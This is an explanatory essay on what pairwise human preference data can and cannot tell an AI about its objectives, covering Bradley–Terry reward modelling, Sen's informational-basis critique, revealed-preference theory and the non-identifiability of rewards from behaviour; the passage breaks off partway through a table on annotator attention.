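# What human preference data can tell an AI about its objectives

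## What does an AI learn from a choice between two answers?

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model can continue almost any document but is not especially useful to the person typing. Anything developers do afterwards to change its behaviour is called post-training. One established method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more answers like those.

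The basic unit of this feedback is the pairwise comparison, a record of which of two answers to the same prompt an annotator picked. An annotator is a person whose comparisons, ratings or comments serve as training data. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can define it. Developers settled on comparisons largely for this reason, since nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open-ended question. Comparisons also work where there is no correct answer to check against, such as when judging which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder.

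Training turns many records of people's choices between two answers into the quantity the AI then maximises. A fact about people that is missing from these records can affect the AI's objective only in some other way, so it matters what each record contains.

### From the annotator's screen to the trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how OpenAI used the procedure to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The core steps have changed little since then.

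The team hired about 40 contractors after a screening test that covered, among other things, skill at spotting harmful output. The contractors first wrote good answers themselves, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, which produced the starting model. For each prompt, usually one that a customer had typed, a contractor then ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Each pair of answers in a ranking became one comparison, so a ranking of four answers gave six comparisons and a ranking of nine gave 36.

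Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on post-training, shows several other screens that developers use to collect preferences. Anthropic's early research interface had an eight-point scale, running from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with no midpoint. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, added a button for ties. Some products offer only a thumb up or down on a single answer. Almost everyone who trains on comparisons, though, reduces them to two labels, "chosen" and "rejected", and stores any ratings separately. A strong preference and a slight one then produce identical records: a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$.

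The next step is to fit a reward model, a function that gives each answer a score for the AI to maximise. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a smaller copy of the starting model, with the last layer changed so that it outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ instead of text. To connect scores with choices they needed an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It takes the chance of picking A over B to be a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

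$$P(A \text{ over } B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

With equal scores the chance is 50%. If A leads by 1 point it is 73%, and if A leads by 2 it is 88%. Fitting means looking for scores under which the recorded choices come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of the logistic loss

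$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all comparisons. If the chosen answer already leads by 2 points, the loss is 0.13 and the comparison hardly changes anything. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13, and the training step pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected one's down much harder.

Annotators often disagree. Any two of the InstructGPT contractors agreed about 73% of the time. Their opposing clicks push the scores in opposite directions, and the gap settles where the pushes balance: if 73 of 100 annotators pick A, and no other comparison interferes, A ends up about 1 point ahead. (This makes the fit a kind of voting rule as well as a statistical estimate.)

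In the last step the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No human takes part. The algorithm maximises the score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first model's probabilities over answers have moved from the second's. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for this movement. Without the penalty, the model could start giving answers unlike any that annotators saw, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. It could also end up giving only a few high-scoring answers.

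A small $\beta$ can turn a moderate preference among annotators into a near-certain choice by the model. In the ideal solution, the model's probability for an answer is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give two answers, A and B, and A's reward is 1 point higher. At $\beta = 1$ the trained model favours A by 2.7 to 1, the same ratio as the annotators, 73% of whom preferred A. At $\beta = 0.1$ it favours A by about 22,000 to 1. Halpern and colleagues warn of the same effect, saying that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow large under optimisation.

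*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rearranges the formula for that ideal solution so that the language model's own probabilities, relative to the starting model's, replace the scores. Developers can then apply the logistic loss directly to the language model, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

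The procedure produces answers that people like. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, and so did contractors who had supplied none of the training data. Ouyang and colleagues also fitted reward models to the choices of four fifths of their annotators. The models predicted 72% of those annotators' choices and 70% of the remaining fifth's. So comparisons contain information about preferences, and some of it transfers from one group of people to another. However, the team said it had matched the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly its contractors and researchers, and not "human values" more broadly.

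### Sen's test for what a rule can take into account

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed a vocabulary for this problem in social choice theory, the study of how to get from many people's preferences or interests to one collective judgement. Sen (1986) wrote in *Information and invariance in normative choice*, "Any principle of choice uses certain types of information and ignores others." The facts that a judgement may depend on make up its information base, and the term applies directly to a learned objective. Majority rule, for example, depends on people's votes. As Sen (2011) notes in *The Informational Basis of Social Choice*, it does not directly take into account whether the voters are prosperous or poor, or how intensely they care.

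Economists once used more information than people's rankings of the alternatives. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999), Sen's Nobel lecture of December 1998, describes how they came to rely on rankings alone. The utilitarians, from Jeremy Bentham on, wanted to add up gains and losses across people, which required comparing one person's gain with another's loss. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins and others persuaded the profession that such comparisons had no scientific basis, since nobody can observe two people's minds to compare them. That left each person's ranking, which is much the same information as a vote provides. Kenneth Arrow then proved that no rule using only rankings can meet a small set of mild-looking conditions. Sen attributed much of the problem to the missing information, and showed that even fairly rough comparisons between people are enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility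 result. Reward modelling starts with roughly the same limited information that welfare economists were using by the 1940s, though developers adopted it for convenience and the economists on principle.

Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, finds the limits of an information base by testing for invariance. Excluding a type of fact means the judgement can't depend on it, so if two situations differ only in facts outside the base, the rule must treat them alike. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, credits Sen's 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* with the approach and gives a formal version. Let $u$ be a list of how well off each person would be in each possible state of affairs. Two lists belong to the same group if the available information can't distinguish them. A rule $f$ passes the test if $f(u) = f(u')$ whenever $u$ and $u'$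 are in the same group. When the groups are coarser, fewer differences between lists can affect the result.

One can test whether a rule ignores a fact by changing only that fact and checking whether the output could change. This is useful because people seldom say what their rules leave out.

Suppose a user asks how to spend less on groceries. Answer A gives four short tips. Answer B gives the same tips at greater length and also suggests skipping lunch. The first annotator picks A because it is shorter, but would hardly have minded B. The second has diabetes, knows that missing a meal can be dangerous for some people, and picks A because B's advice could put someone in hospital.

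Both clicks produce the same record and add the same term to the loss. If the two annotators swapped motives, or if both had the first annotator's mild taste for brevity, the fitted reward model would be exactly the same. The comparison therefore records neither the annotators' reasons nor how much was at stake. This matters when the model scores a new pair, say a short answer that recommends skipping lunch and a long one that does not. The two annotators would probably disagree about this pair. Their earlier clicks do not determine which answer should score higher, but the reward model will still score both, based on the other comparisons and on how the network happens to generalise.

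A reward model also learns from the words of the prompt and both answers. If annotators keep rejecting dangerous advice in long and short answers alike, the model can learn the pattern without anyone stating a reason. It therefore uses more information than the voting rules that Sen criticised, which count the votes for and against an option but ignore what the option is. Stakes are harder to learn this way, because each choice counts equally, however much the person making it has to lose.

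Feedback that a company stores but doesn't use in training also makes no difference to the objective. The InstructGPT contractors rated the overall quality of answers from 1 to 7 and flagged problems such as harmful advice or invented facts. The formula for the reward model's loss doesn't include these ratings or flags, so the resulting objective isn't based on them.

### What unlimited comparisons would leave open

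A related idea from statistics is identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value, meaning that no two different values would produce the same data. If a quantity is not identifiable, collecting more of the same kind of data will not determine it.

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine a unique set of reward scores. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the differences between those scores unchanged, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences, so it predicts the same choices. The added amount can vary from prompt to prompt, so the scores $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y) + f(x)$ fit any set of comparisons equally well for any function $f$. Rafailov and colleagues prove this, and also prove that both versions lead to the same best model under the drift penalty.

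So the ambiguity doesn't harm training, but it does limit what anyone can infer from the scores afterwards. Suppose an answer about chest pain scores 5 and a limerick scores 7. The scores don't show which answer is better, or which of the two users got more out of it, because no annotator compared answers to different prompts. The network has to set some overall level for each prompt's scores, but the comparisons give no reason to prefer one level to another. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero, which is a convention, like measuring heights from sea level.

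A single choice shows which answer someone preferred, but not by how much. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, enough comparisons determine the gaps in score between answers to the same prompt, since doubling every gap would change how often people pick each answer. This relies on the model's assumed link between scores and frequencies.

### Kinds of information

Economists call information ordinal if it shows only which option is better. In Roberts's terms, any other set of numbers in the same order would represent it equally well. Cardinal information also shows how much better. Its zero point and unit can change, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but the relative sizes of the gaps between scores must stay the same. Judging that one person gains more than another loses is an interpersonal comparison, and even complete cardinal scores for both people don't support it without further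 information that relates the units of their scores.

The table applies these distinctions to the grocery example, along with other kinds of fact that could bear on which answer is better.

| Kind of information | Example | Does one comparison record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Order | This annotator picked A over B | Yes |
| Strength | A is better by a wide margin | No; a graded scale can, until someone reduces it to two labels |
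| Comparison between people | The second annotator has more to lose from B than the first | No |
| Indecision | An annotator cannot settle on either answer | No; a tie button catches part of it |
| Beliefs | The annotator thinks that skipping meals is dangerous | No |
| Wellbeing | The person who asked was better off for following A | No |
| Reasons | "It's shorter", or "B could hurt someone" | No |

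### What developers combine with comparisons in 2026

Human comparisons are now one training signal among several. *PaperGym* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the dominant method for reasoning tasks. In this method, a program checks the model's output, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution. Developers also use rubrics, which are lists of written criteria that an AI judge applies to each answer. Some comparisons no longer involve a human choice. Lambert describes pairs that software assembles from a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem.

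A finished model may combine many of these. DeepSeek trained separate expert models for different domains, then merged more than ten of them into one by distillation, in which a student model learns to match its teachers' output probabilities (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). OpenAI attributes the better alignment of its GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to changes ranging from the make-up of the pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning.

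More signals do not necessarily give an AI more information about people. A program that checks a sum can show whether the sum is right, but not who needs the answer or what they need it for. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that even where checking is easy, developers still have to decide what to reward and by how much. In open-ended work, human choices can remain the main signal. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to write grading criteria for research reports, using a mixture of human preferences, format checks and an AI judge's quality scores. The mixture predicted people's choices best, but human preferences alone came close, at around 65% accuracy.

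Ratings and written critiques would fill in some of the empty rows of the table, and both have long been available. Lambert says that critiques and other richer forms of feedback are harder to collect and that developers do not often use them extensively.

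## Does a choice show what a person values?

Fitting a reward model to people's choices makes sense only if those choices are evidence of something worth pursuing. The best-developed account of how choices relate to preferences is revealed-preference theory, from economics. A revealed preference is one inferred from what a person chooses rather than from what they say or feel. Some economists treat it as evidence about the person's mind, while others think it is all that the word "preference" means. Much of the dispute over the theory comes from switching between these two meanings.

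### Preference without psychology

Paul Samuelson started the revealed preference programme in 1938. Economists at the time explained purchases by assuming that shoppers maximise utility, or roughly their satisfaction. Nobody could measure utility, and Robbins had recently argued that nobody could compare it between people either. Samuelson proposed to build the theory of demand only on prices and purchases, which anyone can observe, and a condition that one person's purchases be consistent with each other, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference.

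Suppose a shopper buys basket $a$ at prices $p$ and could have afforded a different basket $b$, so that $p \cdot b \le p \cdot a$. The purchase reveals a preference for $a$ over $b$. The axiom is that the shopper never buys $b$ while $a$ is affordable. So if the shopper does buy $b$ at some other prices $p'$, then $a$ must cost more than $b$ at those prices:

$$p' \cdot a > p' \cdot b$$

Suppose coffee and tea both cost £1 a packet, and the shopper buys six coffees and four teas for £10. Four coffees and six teas would also have cost £10. Later the price of tea rises to £2, and the shopper breaks the axiom by buying the basket with more tea for £16, although the old basket now costs only £14. If coffee had risen to £2 instead, the basket with more tea would cost £14 and the old one £16. Buying the basket with more tea would not break the axiom then, because the old one may have become too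 expensive.

In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to chains of purchases, ruling out loops in which $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$. Other economists applied the idea beyond shopping, to choices from any list of options. A common requirement is that someone who picks an option from a long list also picks it from any shorter list that still includes it. Someone who picks chicken from chicken, beef and fish should still pick chicken when the fish runs out.

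These conditions let economists derive general facts about demand from consistency alone, without asking anyone how they felt. Economists also had a reason to trust purchases over survey answers, since a purchase costs the buyer money. And an economist who judges a policy by people's own choices doesn't need a view about what is good for them.

### Commitment and the last apple

Sen criticized the theory in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). In *Rational Fools* (1977), he summed up his objection by saying that it presumes too little, because there are other ways to learn about people's preferences and welfare, such as asking them. He said it also presumes too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, and the chooser's own welfare may be only one of them.

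The theory can hide this second problem by defining preference in terms of choice. If you choose $x$ and reject $y$, the theorist says that you prefer $x$ and gives it a higher utility. As long as your choices are consistent, you count as maximising your own utility, whether you are, in Sen's words, "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist or a class conscious militant". The theory still has some content, because people's choices could be inconsistent, but this is hard to test. Someone who switches from coffee to tea may just like variety, and over a longer period their tastes may have changed.

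Sen calls the most troublesome kind of motive "commitment". Suppose two people each give £50 to a flood appeal. The first has lain awake thinking about the victims and feels better after giving, which Sen would call "sympathy". The second acts from commitment. This donor would have enjoyed spending the money on dinner and gets no relief from giving, but believes that people who can afford to help should do so. The two donations look identical in bank records, but only the first donor's choice is a guide to what makes that donor better off.

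Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, went after the consistency conditions themselves. The paper's claim is that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. The best-known example concerns a guest at dinner. One apple is left in the fruit basket. The guest can take nothing ($x$) or take the apple ($y$), and politely takes nothing. Had there been a second apple ($z$), the guest would have taken one. Writing $C$ for what the guest chooses from each menu,

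$$C(\{x, y\}) = \{x\}, \qquad C(\{x, y, z\}) = \{y\}$$

The guest likes apples but doesn't take the last one, so the guest picks the apple $y$ from the longer menu, which includes a spare apple, and rejects it from the shorter one. This is reasonable behavior, but it violates the weak axiom and most of the other standard conditions, as would a diner who switched from chicken to beef because the fish had run out. An observer who saw only the choices would have to conclude either that the guest is irrational or that the guest's preference between an apple and nothing depends, for some unknown reason, on whether there is a spare apple.

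Sen gives another example, in which you learn something from the options you are offered. An acquaintance invites you in for tea, and you accept. If the acquaintance offers you tea or cocaine, you go home. You have learned something about the house from the extra option, so having tea there is no longer the same option it was.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, showed that the formal theory can account for the apple example. They add a list $N$ of forbidden pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that a norm forbids choosing from that menu. Here $N$ contains one pair, the menu $\{x, y\}$ and the apple $y$. A chosen option then only has to be at least as good as the other permitted options. When one apple is left, the only permitted option is to take nothing, so taking nothing reveals no preference about apples. When two are left, taking one reveals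 that the guest likes an apple at least as much as nothing, which no longer conflicts with the first choice.

This is a good repair, but I don't think it answers Sen. In a way it supports him, because the list $N$ has to come from somewhere other than the choices, and so an observer must already know the guest's manners to use the theory. If the observer could write any list, they could forbid everything the person didn't choose on every menu, and any pattern of behaviour would then count as consistent.

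### Welfare judgements from choices alone

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended the strictest version of the theory in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, identify its main claims: only choices should count as evidence for or against an economic theory, and two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory. This is sensible for much of economics. Someone forecasting how a sugar tax will affect sales needs to know what people will buy and doesn't need a theory of how they feel about going without soft drinks.

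Gul and Pesendorfer also objected to judging people's welfare by psychological or brain data. They called this "a form of social activism" (quoted in the economics blog Noahpinion, 2015) because it amounts to recommending that people change their preferences or that an authority intervene for them. They argued that standard welfare economics takes preferences as given and assesses institutions. Noahpinion replied that all welfare criteria look fairly arbitrary, and the reply has some force. Letting people's choices settle what is good for them is a moral position that may well be right, but it doesn't follow from the fact that choices are easy to observe.

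Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, take that position openly. They define welfare directly by choice, without claiming that choices reveal a person's true objectives, and ask what to do when someone's choices conflict. They propose a relation they call unambiguous choice, in which $x$ is better than $y$, written $x\,P^*\,y$, if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. If the person's choices between two options conflict, the relation doesn't rank them.

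The relation $P^*$ can't contain a cycle. Suppose $x\,P^*\,y$, $y\,P^*\,z$ and $z\,P^*\,x$, and a person is offered all three options. The person can't choose $y$ because $x$ is available, $z$ because $y$ is available, or $x$ because $z$ is available. But people are assumed to choose something from every menu, so no such cycle exists. If a welfare criterion had cycles, every available option could rank below another.

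The method cannot tell us, though, whether an apple is better than nothing for the dinner guest, who has chosen each when the other was available. Someone who knows about table manners could say more. Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst discard some choices as poor guides to welfare, but they accept that the pattern of choices cannot always show which ones to discard. Their example is a person who picks $y$ over $x$ the day before, then $x$ over $y$ on the day. Some would trust the cooler judgement made in advance, while others would trust the one made when the reward is at hand.

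One could also treat the guest as consistent by describing the options in more detail, so that "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different options. But Bernheim and Rangel point out that if the descriptions include every feature of a situation, each option is available in only one situation, and past choices offer no guidance about new ones.

Daniel Hausman rejects revealed-preference theory, as Sen does, but wants to keep a single notion of preference. For Hausman, a preference is a total comparative evaluation, a ranking that takes in everything the person thinks relevant, including duties and manners. In *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, Hausman (2005) argues that this notion serves Sen's purposes better than recognising several kinds of preference would, provided economists then study the factors that shape preferences. A donor who gives from duty does prefer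 to give, all things considered, but the choice doesn't show that giving makes the donor better off. Choices also depend on beliefs, so they reveal a preference only to someone who knows what the chooser believed.

This seems the most useful way to talk about annotators, because it lets us treat a choice as good evidence of a preference without assuming what the preference was based on or whether satisfying it would benefit anyone.

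### An annotator's click is not a purchase

People who buy coffee pay for it and drink it. The contractors who compared answers for InstructGPT mostly judged replies to prompts that customers had typed, so they didn't need the answers and gave up nothing to get them. Annotators are also usually given instructions about what makes one answer better than another. Economists would call the resulting judgments stated preferences, the kind of evidence that Samuelson's programme was meant to avoid. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) classifies direct comparisons in the same way. Someone who asks a chatbot a question and gives the reply a thumbs up is closer to a buyer, because they wanted the answer.

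Instructions to annotators work much like the guest's manners. Suppose the guidelines rule out any answer that gives a drug dose without a warning. An annotator sees a lively answer that breaks this rule and a dull one that doesn't, and picks the dull one. In Bossert and Suzumura's terms, the lively answer was on the forbidden list, so the choice is no evidence of which answer the annotator liked. The developer wrote the rules, though, and so is better placed than an observer at the dinner table. If the annotators followed the rules, the developer knows which choices to read as rule-following.

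Having nothing at stake is not purely a defect either. Courts look for jurors with no interest in the verdict, and an annotator who gains nothing from either answer may judge more fairly than the person who asked. The trouble is that a careless click costs the annotator little, and the economists' reason for trusting purchases has gone. (Separating considered choices from inattention and mistaken beliefs is a further problem.)

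The set of options can also affect what annotators choose. Suppose one answer dates a treaty to 1847, with a sensible note of doubt, and another confidently gives 1852. An annotator who can't check the date might choose the cautious answer. If a third answer also gives 1852 and explains how the negotiations ended, the same annotator might choose the second answer over the first. Like the offer of cocaine, the extra answer changes what the annotator knows about the other options.

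The usual model of choice rules out such switches. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe its general form, Boltzmann rationality, in which the chance of choosing an option $c$ grows exponentially with its expected utility:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\big)$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option, from random choice at zero to perfect choice at infinity. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the utilities of those two, so a third option can't change them. OpenAI's contractors ranked several answers together, but the loss treats each pair as if the contractor had seen only those two answers.

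### Preferences as a thin summary

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that alignment research has taken over too much of the economists' picture. They describe a cluster of four theses, which they call preferentist, and say that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them:

- People act, at least roughly, so as to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
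- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- An AI aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- An AI aligned with many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Someone can hold some of these views without holding the others. For example, a developer might think that utility functions describe people poorly and still want an AI to give people what they prefer.

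Their central argument about evidence is that preference is a thin concept. It orders two options and leaves out everything else. The ordering might be a disposition to choose, a liking, or a considered judgement in favour of one option. Thick concepts such as health, humour or beauty both describe a thing and evaluate it. People use these concepts to work out what they prefer, so their preferences come from values and reasons, and someone who records only the preferences will struggle to predict what people will prefer in new cases.

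The paper breaks a decision into evaluating, commensurating (weighing different values against each other, where the person can) and deciding. In the grocery example, an annotator first judges each answer for brevity and for safety, then weighs brevity against safety, then clicks. The click records only the last step. Sometimes a person can't do the weighing. In the paper's example, someone choosing between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedoms may be unable to rank the two.

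A more flexible utility function doesn't solve the problem, because very different functions can fit the same choices. Suppose a person buys ten apples and then two oranges. One function that fits gives apples more utility than oranges. Another gives a utility of one to that exact sequence of purchases and zero to everything else, which fits just as well but is useless for predicting the next shopping trip. We need something besides the purchases to justify preferring the first function.

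Language models may already have some of the information that choices leave out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that models trained on human text seem to learn a good deal about how people use evaluative words. This weakens the argument that thin data leads to a thin objective. If a model already has a serviceable concept of medical danger, a few hundred comparisons may be enough to teach it to avoid dangerous answers. But the comparisons must still single out the right concept, and in the grocery example danger and length fit the clicks equally well. Other methods, such as moral graphs, are designed to collect the considerations behind people's choices directly.

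The preferentist picture is common in research on value alignment. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on the subject from 2016 to 2024. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of them, while 9% based values on principles. About 87% used some form of utility maximisation. Most (79%) neither defined nor described what they meant by "values", and 91% didn't identify a particular group of people whose values the AI should follow. Only 29 of the papers gave the number of people who had rated answers.

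Two reviewers read each paper, and they agreed only weakly on whether it defined values, with a kappa of 0.22 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their kappa was 0.47 on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, so the 82% figure is more reliable than the 79% figure. The way the papers were selected is a bigger limitation. Smart and colleagues drew their sample from papers citing four influential works, including the InstructGPT paper and an earlier one on learning from human preferences, and we would expect such papers to use preferences heavily. The review is therefore good evidence about the research that grew up around RLHF, but weaker evidence about alignment research as a whole. It also ends before rubrics and other signals came into wider use in 2026.

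A researcher can use preferences as data without believing that values consist of preferences, as the InstructGPT team's caveat about "human values" showed.

### Incomplete evidence or the wrong target?

Dietrich and List argue, against Gul and Pesendorfer, that what a theory is about can go well beyond the evidence for it. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots to learn how people lived. In the same way, a developer can use clicks as evidence of what people value without equating the two.

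Most of the objections so far concern the evidence of what people prefer. An observer who doesn't know the norm will misread the guest's choice, and a thin record leaves out the reasons, but both problems would shrink if the observer knew more. They don't show that an AI should aim at something other than people's preferences. To settle that, one has to ask whether satisfying everyone's preferences would be a mistake even if the AI knew them completely, including the reasons behind them.

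Suppose a user wants help writing messages to frighten a former partner, and learning more about the user only confirms that wish. If the AI ought to refuse, the reason lies outside this user's preferences, so the thesis that an AI should be aligned with one person's preferences fails as it stands. A preferentist can answer that the former partner's preferences count too. But if enough onlookers would enjoy seeing the partner frightened, a simple sum of everyone's preferences could still favour sending the messages. Preventing that result requires a rule about which preferences count, and more preference data won't provide one.

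A better reply for the preferentist is to aim at what people would prefer if they were better informed and had thought harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are themselves attracted to reading choices in this forgiving way when inferring what people want. This approach deals with many mistakes, but perhaps not with the determined harasser, or with people who have learned to want little because they have little. As the idealised person differs more from the real one, the result depends more on the theorist's standard of good thinking and less on anyone's choices.

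"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI should meet standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. This changes the AI's target, but preference data would still be useful, because people show which standards they accept partly by choosing between them, and comparisons can show whether an answer meets an agreed standard. The paper's critique therefore establishes that comparisons are incomplete evidence, and it gives good reason to reject one user's actual preferences as the whole target. It doesn't settle whether informed preferences, fairly combined, would be a worse target than negotiated standards.

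Standard training, however, largely treats annotators' choices as the target rather than as evidence of what they value. It has no separate variable for the value behind a choice, so whatever influenced the annotators, including manners and guidelines, goes into the score that the AI maximises. Developers can still change what the choices measure by changing the question, even with the same loss function. If they ask which answer is more honest, instead of which one the annotator would rather receive, they collect judgements about honesty rather than preferences, and an annotator may dislike the answer they choose.

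## Can more comparisons separate preferences from mistakes?

Mistakes influence some of the choices annotators make. An annotator may believe a confident falsehood, miss a bug in code, or click on the longer answer out of habit. Careless slips do limited harm because they go in both directions and mostly just shrink the gaps between scores. When many annotators err in the same direction, collecting more comparisons measures the error more precisely but doesn't remove it.

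To remove the mistakes, a developer would have to infer what annotators wanted from what they chose. But a choice depends on what people want, what they believe and how they decide. Suppose the two grocery answers differ only in B's advice to skip lunch. One annotator thinks the advice has a 10% chance of hurting someone and counts that harm as 20 points, so B loses 2 points in expectation. Another puts the chance at 50% and counts the harm as 4 points, so B again loses 2 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both annotators pick A 88% of the time, however many comparisons they make. Yet they would want different things from an AI that knew the true risk. If the risk were 1%, avoiding it would be worth 0.2 points to the first annotator and only 0.04 to the second.

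### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an observer could do this by watching someone for long enough, without assuming that the person is rational. They considered the best case, in which the observer already knows how the world responds to each action and knows the person's policy $\pi$, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, so further watching couldn't add anything.

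They then describe the person as a pair. A reward function $R$ scores each action in each situation, and a planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy. All the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness go into the planner. A pair fits the observed behaviour if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Their first theorem takes one line to prove. The behaviour rules out no reward function, because a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives is compatible with all of them. Whatever policy an AI then follows, there is some reward function under which its regret (its shortfall from the best it could have done) is at least half the largest regret possible.

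Few people would take seriously a planner that ignores its input, but there is a more awkward case. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A chess player who wants to win and usually finds good moves makes the same moves as one who wants to lose but usually picks good moves by mistake.

Scientists usually deal with surplus explanations by preferring the simple ones. The main argument of the paper is that this doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing in question, and reason as follows:

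1. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy.
2. Some absurd pairs are barely more complex than the policy. One gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and adds a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward. On this account the person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they do.
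3. Flipping both signs takes very little extra code, so a sensible pair and its opposite are about equally complex.
4. The sensible pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones. It has to contain a great deal of detail about human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to sway people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine.

The fourth step is a conjecture. The paper supports it with evidence that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person. The argument also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language that makes any chosen pair the shortest. The same argument may also count against using simplicity to find physical laws. Physicists split what they observe into laws and initial conditions, and one could invent absurd splits there too, with nearly all the detail in one half. Anyone who trusts simplicity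 to find the right laws therefore has some reason to doubt the conjecture.

The third step doesn't depend on it, though. A program that picks the highest-scoring action is about as short as one that picks the lowest, so simplicity gives little reason to think that the chess player wants to win.

False beliefs, like a backwards planner, can make opposite preferences produce the same choice. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one possible hand can beat. Bob has been betting as though he has that hand, and Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. Watching how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards could help separate the two explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but say that anyone who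 interprets her play this way has already assumed a great deal about how people work. They call such assumptions normative. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone cannot supply them. Since people often agree about what others want, they presumably share many of these assumptions.

Reward modelling also relies on a normative assumption. The Bradley–Terry model rules out annotators who prefer bad answers but choose the opposite of what they prefer, which seems safe enough. But it also assumes that only the difference in value between two answers influences the choice, and that is much more doubtful.

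### Three explanations for one 70% majority

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, works out what happens when annotators have limited attention. Let $q$ be the share of annotators who pick A over B. In Xing's model, the log-odds of picking A are

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta^*$$

Here $\Delta^*$ is A's true advantage, as an annotator would judge it after taking in everything relevant. The attention multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ measures how strongly that advantage affects the choice. The default $\eta$ covers whatever pushes people towards A regardless of its merits, such as its position on the screen, its format or habit. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case with $\eta = 0$ and $\beta = 1$.

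If 70% of annotators pick A, the log-odds are about 0.85. Many combinations produce that number, including these:

| What is going on | Default $\eta$ | Attention $\beta$ | True advantage $\Delta^*$ | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better and annotators notice | 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| A is far better, but they mostly overlook why | 0 | 0.2 | 4.25 | 0.85 |
| A is worse, but they habitually pick answers like it | 1.85 | 1 | −1 | 0.85 |

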